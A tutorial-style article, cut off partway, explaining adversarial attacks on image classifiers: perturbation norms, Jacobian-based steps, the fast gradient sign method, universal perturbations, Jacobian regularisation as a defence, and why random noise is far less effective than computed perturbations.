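# Jacobian-based adversarial attacks, the Carlini-Wagner attack and random noise

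## Adversarial examples and the terms used to describe attacks

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that a network had labelled correctly and altered them so faintly that a person could hardly see the difference. The network then labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The change added to the original input is called the perturbation and written δ, so an input x becomes x + δ.

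Attackers can choose δ in several ways. Some attacks use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every network output with respect to every input, to find the most useful inputs to change. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced one such attack, the saliency map attack (JSMA). Other attacks use many optimisation steps to minimise one quantity that combines the size of δ with the amount by which other classes still outscore the target class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks of this kind. Random noise is a δ drawn by chance, without derivatives, and it usually leaves the label unchanged at sizes that suffice for an attack.

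### A classifier as a function

A grey-scale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, so a network receives it as 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel. Inception v3, one of the networks that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers.

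The classifier turns this list into one score per class. All its layers except the last step compute the logits Z(x), raw scores that can be any real numbers, one for each class. The last step is the softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities F(x) that sum to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The network's answer, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so C(x) is class 1. The softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the class with the highest logit is always the most probable. But it changes the derivatives, so it matters whether an attack works on the logits Z or the probabilities F.

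If an attacker wants the model to output class 3, the logit gap is the largest logit of any other class minus the logit of class 3, here 2 − 0 = 2. The attack succeeds when the gap falls below zero. The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score, and the attacker tries to move x across it with a small perturbation δ.

### What the attacker wants and knows

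A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong class. With ten classes, an attacker who needs only an error can run a targeted attack for each of the nine wrong classes and keep the smallest perturbation that works. Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as a faster and often less accurate version of this procedure. Some targets are much easier to reach than others, depending on the image, so they report results for the easiest target, a random one and the hardest.

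Older security papers use "targeted" in another sense. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, uses it for an attack on particular inputs or users, and calls an attack with a chosen wrong class "error-specific".

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and so can compute any derivative of any output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes the training data in its definition, but Papernot and colleagues point out that their method does not need it. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST still studies the white-box case because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the network's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs.

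### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Researchers mostly use one of three numbers to measure how slight a perturbation is. For example, the perturbation to an image of four pixels could be δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

- The L0 size is the number of inputs changed, here 2.
- The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L∞ size is the largest change to any one input, here 0.4.

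The choice of distance measure can change which of two perturbations counts as smaller. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white has a size of 1 under L0, L2 and L∞. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.02 has an L0 size of 784, an L2 size of 0.56 and an L∞ size of 0.02. The single-pixel change is therefore much smaller under L0 but larger under L2 and L∞. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three measures matches human perception exactly, and they use all three because earlier attacks and defences had done so.

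Differences in units often cause confusion when comparing papers. Szegedy and colleagues report the root mean square change per pixel, which is the L2 size divided by the square root of the number of pixels. Their average of 0.058 for one small MNIST network therefore corresponds to an L2 size of about 1.6. L0 is also ambiguous for colour images. Carlini and Wagner normally count a pixel once however many of its three colour values change, whereas JSMA counts each value separately, so the same change can have an L0 size three times as large under JSMA's count.

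The changed input must also be a valid one. For images this means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1:

0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a limit known in optimisation as a box constraint. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1, and a white pixel can only get darker, so an attack cannot always make the change that the derivatives indicate. Image files restrict the values further by storing brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignore this second restriction during the search and round at the end. Rounding slightly degrades the result, and they adjust single pixel values afterwards if they need to restore it.

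### Two ways to pose the search

Researchers studied how to fool classifiers deliberately before they applied the idea to deep networks. Biggio and Roli trace the idea to 2004 work on spam filters, which showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get an email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. In 2013 two groups independently developed a more general method that follows the gradient of the classifier's output.

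Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper of 2013 that went online four years later, came to the problem from computer security. They wanted to know whether malicious PDF files could slip past a learned detector. Their detector computes a score g(x), negative for files it treats as legitimate, and the attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

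where x⁰ is the original file and d measures the distance from it. The method takes small steps against the gradient of g, and whenever a step leaves the permitted region it moves the sample back to the region's edge. Getting g just below zero would be enough to fool the detector. Biggio and colleagues push it as low as they can, because a defender could stop a sample that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold a little.

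PDF files impose their own version of the box constraint. Removing an object tends to corrupt the file, so the attacker may only add keywords. Against a linear support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier than a neural network, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough. The method also changed an image of a "3" until a classifier of that kind labelled it "7", although it hardly looked like a 7. Neural networks were harder to evade at first. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to regions where g is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero and the descent stops after a few steps. Adding a term to the objective that draws the sample towards known legitimate files allowed the search to continue. The networks' apparent resistance therefore came at least partly from the attack's lack of a usable gradient, a problem that recurs with later defences.

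Szegedy and colleagues had a different motive. They were trying to understand what networks learn, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli they expected to see visible changes to the object or its background, and were surprised to find almost none. In the notation used above, they posed the problem as

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

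where t is the target class and n the number of inputs. The condition C(x + δ) = t is what makes this hard. It is either true or false, and while it is false it gives an optimiser no indication of which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is a smooth measure of how far the network's output is from the target class t. A common choice is the cross-entropy, −log F(x + δ)ₜ, which falls towards zero as the probability of t approaches 1. They solved the problem with a box-constrained version of L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that combines the gradient with an estimate of curvature built from recent steps.

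The constant c sets how much the size of δ counts relative to the loss. If c is large, the optimiser keeps δ tiny and the label may not change; if c is small, the label changes but δ is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c, but because c multiplies the size in their formula, the largest successful c gives the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner later multiplied the loss by the constant instead, so in their formulas a larger c gives more weight to reaching the wrong class.

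The penalty method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its input. The method therefore finds a perturbation that works but may not be the smallest. Szegedy and colleagues still used it to find a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. For the ostrich images, made against the image classifier AlexNet, the root mean square change averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, less than one hundredth of the brightness range.

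These two problems are the prototypes of two families of attack. A fixed-budget attack, like that of Biggio and colleagues, does as much damage as it can within a set perturbation size ε. A minimum-norm attack, like that of Szegedy and colleagues, looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) places the Carlini-Wagner attack in the minimum-norm family because, like Szegedy and colleagues' attack, it minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of over 100 attack implementations, treats the families as two ends of one trade-off, because an attacker who accepts a larger δ can get a more confident error. It also turns fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm ones by searching for the smallest ε at which they still succeed, and some of the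 converted attacks rank among the best in the benchmark.

### What success rate and mean distortion measure

Researchers usually report the success rate of a fixed-budget attack, the fraction of test inputs for which it finds an adversarial perturbation of size at most ε. In symbols, this is the fraction of inputs x with dₓ ≤ ε, where dₓ is the size of the perturbation found for x, or infinity if the attack found none. The success rate at one ε does not show whether an attack that succeeds on 60% of images would reach 100% at a slightly larger budget or never exceed 60%. An attack that still fails on some images with no limit on perturbation size is probably faulty or misapplied, because it could replace the whole image.

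Results for minimum-norm attacks are usually reported as the mean distortion, the average size of the perturbations found. This average covers only successful attacks, so it can be badly misleading when some attacks fail. For example, Carlini and Wagner tested several candidate loss functions on MNIST. With one based on the softmax probabilities, the mean L2 distortion was 4.55 for the easiest target class, 3.22 for a random one and 2.93 for the hardest. The mean fell because the success rate dropped from 80% to 44% to 18%, leaving only the images that were easy to attack in the average. A loss based on the logits succeeded every time on the hardest targets, with a mean of 6.03, about twice as large. The mean distortion is therefore of little use without the success rate. The median is more reliable if failures are counted as infinitely large, since it is then the perturbation size at which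 half of the attacks succeed.

Biggio and Roli argue more generally that minimal perturbations can support claims only about an average level of change, and that a security test should instead use high-confidence attacks at a series of increasing budgets. This is a valid criticism of reporting the mean, but a weaker one of minimum-norm attacks themselves. A single run of such an attack gives the individual sizes dₓ, from which one can plot the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly at every budget ε.

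Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the curves of two networks can cross, so that the network that looks stronger at one budget is weaker at another. When they varied ε from the reference value used in a popular public ranking, 17 defended networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, moved at least five places in rank under L2.

Even the full curve depends on the attack that produced it. Every dₓ is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that would fool the network on that input, and a better attack can only lower it. If an attack finds no adversarial example within a given perturbation budget, the network may be robust within that budget, or the attack may have missed one.

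## The Jacobian and the best small step it gives

To find a small perturbation that works, an attacker needs to know how strongly each logit responds to each input. The Jacobian records these responses. For a classifier with K classes and n inputs it is a table J with K rows and n columns:

Jₖᵢ = ∂Z(x)ₖ / ∂xᵢ

The entry Jₖᵢ is the rate at which the logit of class k changes as input i rises and the other inputs stay fixed. Row k is therefore the gradient of class k's logit, and column i lists the effects of input i on every class. An MNIST classifier has a Jacobian of 10 rows and 784 columns. Each image has its own Jacobian because a neural network's derivatives depend on the pixel values.

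Multiplying J by a perturbation gives an estimate of the new logits:

Z(x + δ) ≈ Z(x) + Jδ

This is the first-order Taylor approximation. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) uses it as the starting point for studying a network's stability. The terms it omits are of order δ squared, so halving a small perturbation halves the predicted change in the logits but cuts the error to about a quarter. If δ is small enough, the Jacobian determines what happens to the label. How small δ must be depends on the network and can only be found by experiment.

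### A model with four inputs

This example uses a model small enough to work through by hand, with four inputs and three classes. Each input starts at 0 and can be increased to at most 1. The model chooses the source class, and the attacker wants it to choose the target class.

| | Logit at x | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 8 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Target | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
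| Third class | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Target minus source | −7 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows of derivatives form the Jacobian. The model is linear, so the approximation is exact and the Jacobian is the same at every input. The logit gap is 8 − 1 = 7.

Raising input 1 from 0 to 1 lowers the source logit to 6 and raises the target logit to 4. The gap shrinks from 7 to 2, a fall of 5, which is the first entry of the bottom row. In general a perturbation reduces the gap by

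(Jₜ − Jₛ)·δ

where Jₜ and Jₛ are the target and source rows. The row difference (5, 3, 0, 1) is thus the direction that closes the gap fastest for a given Euclidean length.

The target row alone would be a worse guide. Its largest entry is the 4 under input 2, but input 2 also raises the source logit, so it closes the gap by only 3. Input 3 lowers both logits equally and has no effect on the gap. An attacker should also watch the third class, because its logit could overtake the source's during the attack and the target logit would then have to exceed it instead, though in this model it stays far below.

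### What the derivatives cost

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a network is trained, also computes the Jacobian. A forward pass runs the network on x and stores the output of every layer. The backward pass starts at one logit and works towards the input, using the chain rule at each layer to turn derivatives with respect to that layer's output into derivatives with respect to its input. The result is the derivative of that logit with respect to every pixel, which is one row of J, so the full Jacobian takes K backward passes.

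Differentiation can also run forwards, from one input to the outputs, with each pass producing one column of the Jacobian. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing a full Jacobian takes K × c times as much computation as running the network once when working backwards, and n × c times as much when working forwards. The constant c is below 6 and typically 2 or 3. For an MNIST classifier, working backwards takes 10 passes, which require about as much computation as 20 to 30 runs of the network, while working forwards takes 784 passes. For Inception v3 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, even working backwards takes 1,000 passes, and the Jacobian has 268 million entries. Memory is less of a problem if the whole Jacobian doesn't need to be stored. According to the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*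 (2024), the memory that the backward passes use depends on the stored layer outputs and is not multiplied by the number of rows.

An attacker can usually avoid this extra computation. A backward pass from any weighted combination of the logits returns the same weighted combination of the Jacobian's rows. A single pass with a weight of 1 on the target logit and −1 on the source logit therefore gives Jₜ − Jₛ.

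### Loss gradients are mixtures of rows

Many attacks follow the gradient of a loss instead of a difference of rows. The two are closely related. A loss depends on the input only through the logits, so by the chain rule

∇L = Σₖ (∂L/∂Zₖ) Jₖ

and the gradient of any loss is a weighted sum of Jacobian rows. The choice of loss only sets the weights. For the cross-entropy, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, write the weights as the network's probabilities minus the desired ones. Each class k gets the weight F(x)ₖ, except that the class named in the loss gets F(x)ₖ − 1.

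In the small model the softmax gives the source a probability of about 0.9988, the target 0.0009 and the third class 0.0003. An attacker who wants to reduce the cross-entropy of the target class moves against its gradient, in the direction

−∇L ≈ (4.995, 2.997, −0.001, 1.000)

which is almost exactly the row difference. An untargeted attacker would instead increase the cross-entropy of the source class. The gradient is then about (0.0049, 0.0027, 0.0010, 0.0002), which points in a broadly similar direction but is roughly a thousand times shorter. The network is so confident in the source class that the loss barely responds to a small change. An attack that uses only the direction of the gradient loses nothing by this, as long as the computer can still represent the numbers.

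### The best step for each measure of size

Let g be the direction of progress, either a row difference or a loss gradient with its sign chosen so that moving along g helps the attacker. To first order, a perturbation δ makes progress g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ. The attacker's best perturbation of limited size is the one that makes the most progress, and it depends on how we measure size.

Under an L∞ limit of ε, every input may move by up to ε, whatever the others do. Input i contributes most when it moves the full distance in the direction of its derivative, so

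δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ)

and each input adds ε|gᵢ|. The total progress is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g, its L1 norm ‖g‖₁. A pixel with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative, because the limit applies to each pixel separately.

An L2 limit makes the inputs compete for one budget. The product g·δ equals ‖g‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, and it is largest when they point the same way. The best step is therefore the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

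δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Its progress is ε‖g‖₂. Influential inputs move further than others, in proportion to their derivatives.

Under an L0 limit of m, the best step changes the m inputs for which |gᵢ| times the available range is largest, and moves each as far as its range allows. When all inputs have equal room, these are the inputs with the m largest values of |gᵢ|. The box constraint is essential here because, without it, changing a single input with a non-zero derivative by a large enough amount could close any gap in a linear model.

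Lyu and colleagues derive one formula that covers the whole family of p-norms, where L2 is p = 2 and L∞ is the limit of large p:

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

As p grows, the exponent goes to zero and the bracketed term approaches 1, leaving only the sign. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the entire budget goes to the input with the largest derivative. L1, the sum of the absolute changes, therefore gives sparse perturbations, much as L0 does. All these steps are optimal only for the linear approximation. For a smooth loss, *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the L∞ and L2 steps fall short of the true optimum by an amount of order ε².

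The size of the smallest step that closes a gap is the gap divided by the rate of progress. In the small model, the gap is 7 and g = (5, 3, 0, 1), which has an L1 norm of 9 and an L2 norm of √35, about 5.92. The L∞ size needed is 7/9, or about 0.78, and the L2 size is 7/√35, or about 1.18. Under L0, the attacker first raises input 1 to its limit, which closes 5 of the 7. Raising input 2 by two thirds closes the remaining 2, so the smallest L0 step changes two inputs.

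| Smallest step under | δ | L0 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.78, 0.78, 0, 0.78) | 3 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| L2 | (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2) | 3 | 1.18 | 1 |
| L0 | (1, 0.67, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.20 | 1 |

Each perturbation brings the source and target logits to a tie, and a slightly larger one changes the label. Each is the smallest of the three only by its own measure. The L2 step stays within the box, with input 1 ending exactly at its limit of 1. If the gap were 8, the formula would give input 1 a value of 1.14, so the attacker would have to stop it at 1 and make up the difference with inputs 2 and 4.

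### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the L∞ step into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

where y is the correct label and L the loss used in training. The attack needs one forward and one backward pass. Pixels that leave the valid range go back to its edge, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes. That review also mentions a variant, the fast gradient value method, that uses the gradient without taking its sign. For a targeted attack, one puts the target class t in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) interprets the targeted version as a single step of gradient descent on the loss for t.

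FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry and discards its size, as the targeted version shows in the small model. The third entry of −∇L is only −0.001, but the FGSM step for input 3 is still the full −ε, which does nothing to narrow the gap. Input 3 is already at 0 and cannot go lower, but a pixel in the middle of its range would have moved. Such changes increase the perturbation's L2 and L0 size without increasing its L∞ size. FGSM therefore suits the L∞ measure but gives a poor estimate of the smallest L2 or L0 perturbation.

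Goodfellow and colleagues designed the method to test an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are close to linear, whereas researchers had previously suspected extreme nonlinearity. Consider a linear unit that computes w·x from n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. The sign step changes its output by εmn, so many negligible changes add up. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the output moves by 7.84. This change grows in proportion to n only if the weights stay the same size as inputs are added. If they shrink as 1/√n, a common choice when training starts, the change grows as √n. Modern networks use components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. If the linear explanation is right, an attack that treats the whole network as linear should work.

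This step worked on most images. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed test images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, but the pixel values had been rescaled, so this ε is not a tenth of the brightness range. On ImageNet, changing each pixel value by 0.007 made GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

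An ε of 0.25 is visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. Later networks failed under far smaller changes. Agarwal, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks*, attacked DenseNet-161, an ImageNet classifier. FGSM with changes of at most 0.3/256 reduced its accuracy from 77.14% to 35.2%, and 0.75/256 reduced it to 15.19%. The smaller change is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so saving the image would round it away. The 35.2% result therefore applies to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers to the network.

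These results are good evidence that the gradient at x remains useful over the distance to the nearest wrong class. They are weaker evidence that networks are nearly linear in general, because an attack can succeed even when the linear approximation is inaccurate, as long as the logits move far enough in roughly the right direction. The sign step is exactly optimal for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression distinguishing 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The maxout network's error rate was lower, at 89.4%, possibly because the gradient changed along the way or because some images needed a larger ε. Taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient before each one makes a changing gradient less of a problem.

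FGSM was also fast enough to make adversarial training practical. In this defence, the developer perturbs the training images and trains the network to label them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this, but their L-BFGS attack was too slow for extensive experiments. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new perturbations throughout training, and the maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This figure covers only the kind of attack used in training.

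### Moving the whole output

Some networks have no classes. A regression network might output the coordinates of an object, and an attacker may want to move this output as far as possible in any direction. There is then no logit gap and no preferred combination of rows. The problem becomes

maximise ‖Jδ‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

and the solution is ε times the top right singular vector of J, the unit vector that J stretches the most. The amount of stretching is the largest singular value σ, so the output moves by εσ. If the network has only one output, J has a single row and the singular vector is again the rescaled gradient.

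In the small model the top singular vector is about (0.62, 0.71, −0.24, 0.25). If we ignore the box constraint, a step of length 1 along it moves the vector of three logits by 5.25 and closes the gap by 5.45. A step of the same length along the row difference moves the logits by 4.93 and closes the gap by 5.92. The row difference is therefore better for reaching the target class, although the singular vector disturbs the output more as a whole.

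The power method finds the top singular vector without writing out the Jacobian. It starts from a random vector v, computes Jv, multiplies the result by the transpose of J, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. The components that J stretches most grow fastest, until v points along the top singular vector. Automatic differentiation can compute both products directly.

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used this approach to build universal perturbations, each of which changes the labels of many images. They worked with the Jacobian of a hidden layer, assuming that a large disturbance there would change the label. To find one δ for many images, they stacked the Jacobians of 64 images and searched for the vector that the stacked matrix stretches most. For one layer of the image classifier VGG-19, this matrix would have taken about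 30 terabytes to store. They also replaced the L2 limit with an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, which required a generalised power method.

The best perturbation changed the network's label on more than 60% of 50,000 ImageNet images, almost none of which had been used to construct it. The best rates that Khrulkov and Oseledets list for VGG-16 and ResNet50 are lower, at 52% and 44%. A perturbation built from only 16 images achieved a rate of 56% on VGG-19, whereas the earlier method for universal perturbations needed about 3,000 images for similar results. Evidently the directions to which these networks are most sensitive overlap a great deal from image to image.

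### Does a large Jacobian make a network vulnerable?

If derivatives carry a perturbation to the output, a network with smaller derivatives ought to be safer. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, make this precise. To first order, the L2 distance from x to the boundary between the source class s and another class k is

d = (Zₛ − Zₖ) / ‖Jₛ − Jₖ‖₂

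which is the calculation that gave 7/√35 above. They then show that the smallest such distance, over all classes k, is at least

minₖ (Zₛ − Zₖ) / (√2 · ‖J‖_F)

where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the small model ‖J‖_F is √43, about 6.56, so the formula guarantees a distance of at least 0.75. The true distance is 1.18.

Both formulas have a logit difference in the numerator, so the size of the Jacobian means little by itself. Dividing every logit of the small model by 10 makes the Jacobian ten times smaller, but it also reduces the gap to 0.7, so the attacker needs the same perturbation as before. Published norms are hard to compare for the same reason. Jakubovitz and Giryes report an average norm of 0.14 for an undefended MNIST network, and Hoffman and colleagues report 32.9 for another. Both networks classify about 99% of test images correctly,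 and the 200-fold difference probably reflects how the two groups scaled their inputs and outputs.

Jacobian regularisation tests the idea by adding a multiple of the Jacobian's norm to the training loss. Training then reduces the derivatives, while the usual cross-entropy term keeps the correct logit well above the others. Jakubovitz and Giryes applied this penalty in an extra phase after normal training. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and divided the L2 size of each perturbation by the L2 size of the image.

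| | Test accuracy, MNIST | Relative perturbation, MNIST | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Relative perturbation, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Both | 98% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The penalty clearly helped against DeepFool, but on MNIST the perturbation needed for the attack grew by only two thirds while the norm fell by a factor of more than four, from 0.14 to 0.0315. Smaller logit differences are one likely reason. Against JSMA, which changes few pixels, the penalty did better than the alternatives on CIFAR-10 but worse on MNIST than a penalty on the gradient of the loss. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute the MNIST result to the fact that the Frobenius norm controls L2 changes, while JSMA minimises L0.

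The exact penalty needs a backward pass for every class at every training step. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) avoided this by penalising a random combination of the rows, with no loss of accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues, who analysed the shortcut in more detail, draw a random unit vector v with one entry per class, compute vJ in one backward pass, and use K‖vJ‖² to estimate the squared Frobenius norm. The estimate is correct on average, and its errors largely cancel over a batch of images. Training on MNIST took about 1.3 times as long as usual. The combination has to be random because the rows could cancel in a fixed one even when each row is large. *ROAD* (2026), a method for training image generators, uses random combinations to avoid this cancellation and because the exact calculation still takes too much computation.

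With this penalty, Hoffman and colleagues reduced the Jacobian norm of their MNIST network from 32.9 to 1.1 without losing accuracy. The network then withstood random noise, repeated sign steps and the Carlini-Wagner attack better than networks with other regularisers. It also outperformed adversarial training, but the comparison favoured it because adversarial training used changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the repeated sign steps could change a pixel by up to 32/255, about 0.125.

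Jacobian penalties helped much less in a more recent test on harder data. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) trained a large convolutional network with several of these penalties on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. Without a penalty, the network classified 24.4% of images correctly under FGSM and 11.7% under a two-step attack. With the Frobenius penalty, the figures were 23.5% and 13.3%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the same penalty raised accuracy under the two-step attack from 20.2% to 20.7%. Their own penalty, which targets the single input with the largest derivatives, did somewhat better under that attack, reaching 14.5% on CIFAR-100 and 23.4% on TinyImageNet. A two-step attack is weak, and a stronger one would probably shrink these gains.

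Khrulkov and Oseledets's results are also evidence against a simple link between the size of a layer's singular value and vulnerability. Within VGG-19, the layer with a singular value of 785 produced the perturbation with the 60% fooling rate, while a layer with a value of 3,064 produced one with a 52% rate. The relation was closer between networks, since ResNet50 had both the smallest singular values and the lowest fooling rates. However, differences in the scale of the layers' outputs confound both comparisons.

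*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights usually have small adversarial perturbations. A central step is to show that the Jacobian is unlikely to be small, because each layer will probably not shrink a given vector by much. Trained weights are not random, so the proof does not establish how far training can prevent such perturbations.

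A useful classifier has to respond to some changes in its input, so training cannot remove its sensitivity completely. A constant function is the most robust, because its Jacobian is zero everywhere, but it assigns every image to the same class. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) examines classifiers whose Jacobians are zero at the training data, both in theory and by training a network on 1,000 MNIST images with a Jacobian penalty. It finds that they lose accuracy. The penalty can only make a useful classifier respond less to the changes that an attacker would choose.

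## Why a computed direction needs less change than a random one

The shortest L2 perturbation that reaches a flat decision boundary runs along the gradient g, and its length r is the logit gap divided by ‖g‖₂. An attacker without derivatives could instead add random noise and hope to cross the same boundary. The following calculation of how long that noise must be uses d for the number of inputs.

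Let u be a uniformly random direction of length 1. Moving along u closes the gap at the rate g·u = ‖g‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and g, so the noise needs a length of r / cos θ. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first points along g, cos θ is the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d, and cos θ is typically about 1/√d in size. The noise must therefore be about √d times as long as r.

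For MNIST, √d is 28, and a random direction typically makes an angle of about 88 degrees with the gradient. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so √d is 388 and the angle is typically within about 0.15 degrees of a right angle. In the small model with four inputs, √d is only 2, and a random perturbation typically needs a length of 2.37, compared with 1.18 along the gradient. The box constraint doesn't allow a length of 2.37, because the largest possible perturbation, which raises all four inputs from 0 to 1, has length 2.

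The cosine varies from draw to draw, and half of all directions lead away from the boundary. When d is large, √d·cos θ almost exactly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Noise of length √d·r therefore crosses the boundary about 16% of the time. The rate falls to 2.3% for noise half as long and 0.1% for noise a third as long. Noise of length r reaches the boundary only if it points exactly along g.

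In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved this √d law for two-class linear classifiers. They wanted to explain why the networks of Szegedy and colleagues tolerated random noise so much better than computed perturbations.

### Random signs under an L∞ limit

Under an L∞ limit of ε, the sign step makes progress ε‖g‖₁. If the attacker chooses each sign at random, the contributions ±εgᵢ largely cancel, and the typical progress is only ε‖g‖₂. The computed signs therefore make ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ times as much progress. When the entries of g are normally distributed, this factor is about √(2d/π), or 22 for 784 inputs. In the small model it is 9/5.92, about 1.5, so random signs typically need an L∞ size of 1.18 instead of 0.78.

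The factor depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the inputs. It is √d if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove that the same factor applies to noise drawn uniformly from all perturbations within the L∞ limit, up to a constant that depends on the required success rate.

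They fitted that constant on a linear MNIST classifier by finding the noise size at which 1.5% of draws changed the label. Without refitting, the same constant accurately predicted the noise tolerance of VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images for several measures of noise size, which is good support for the theory. The theory also explains why rounding does little harm, since rounding errors behave much like random noise. VGG-19 gave most images the same label even when only 3 bits encoded the brightness.

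### A worst-case search inside a random subspace

An attacker may be able to search only among combinations of m randomly chosen directions, which Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) call semi-random noise in *Robustness of classifiers*. With m = 1 it is ordinary noise in either direction along a random line, and with m = d it is an unrestricted attack.

The best perturbation inside such a subspace follows the part of the gradient that lies in it. Each of d perpendicular directions carries on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length, so m of them carry m/d. The visible part of the gradient has a length of about √(m/d)·‖g‖₂, and the smallest perturbation inside the subspace is about

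√(d/m) · r

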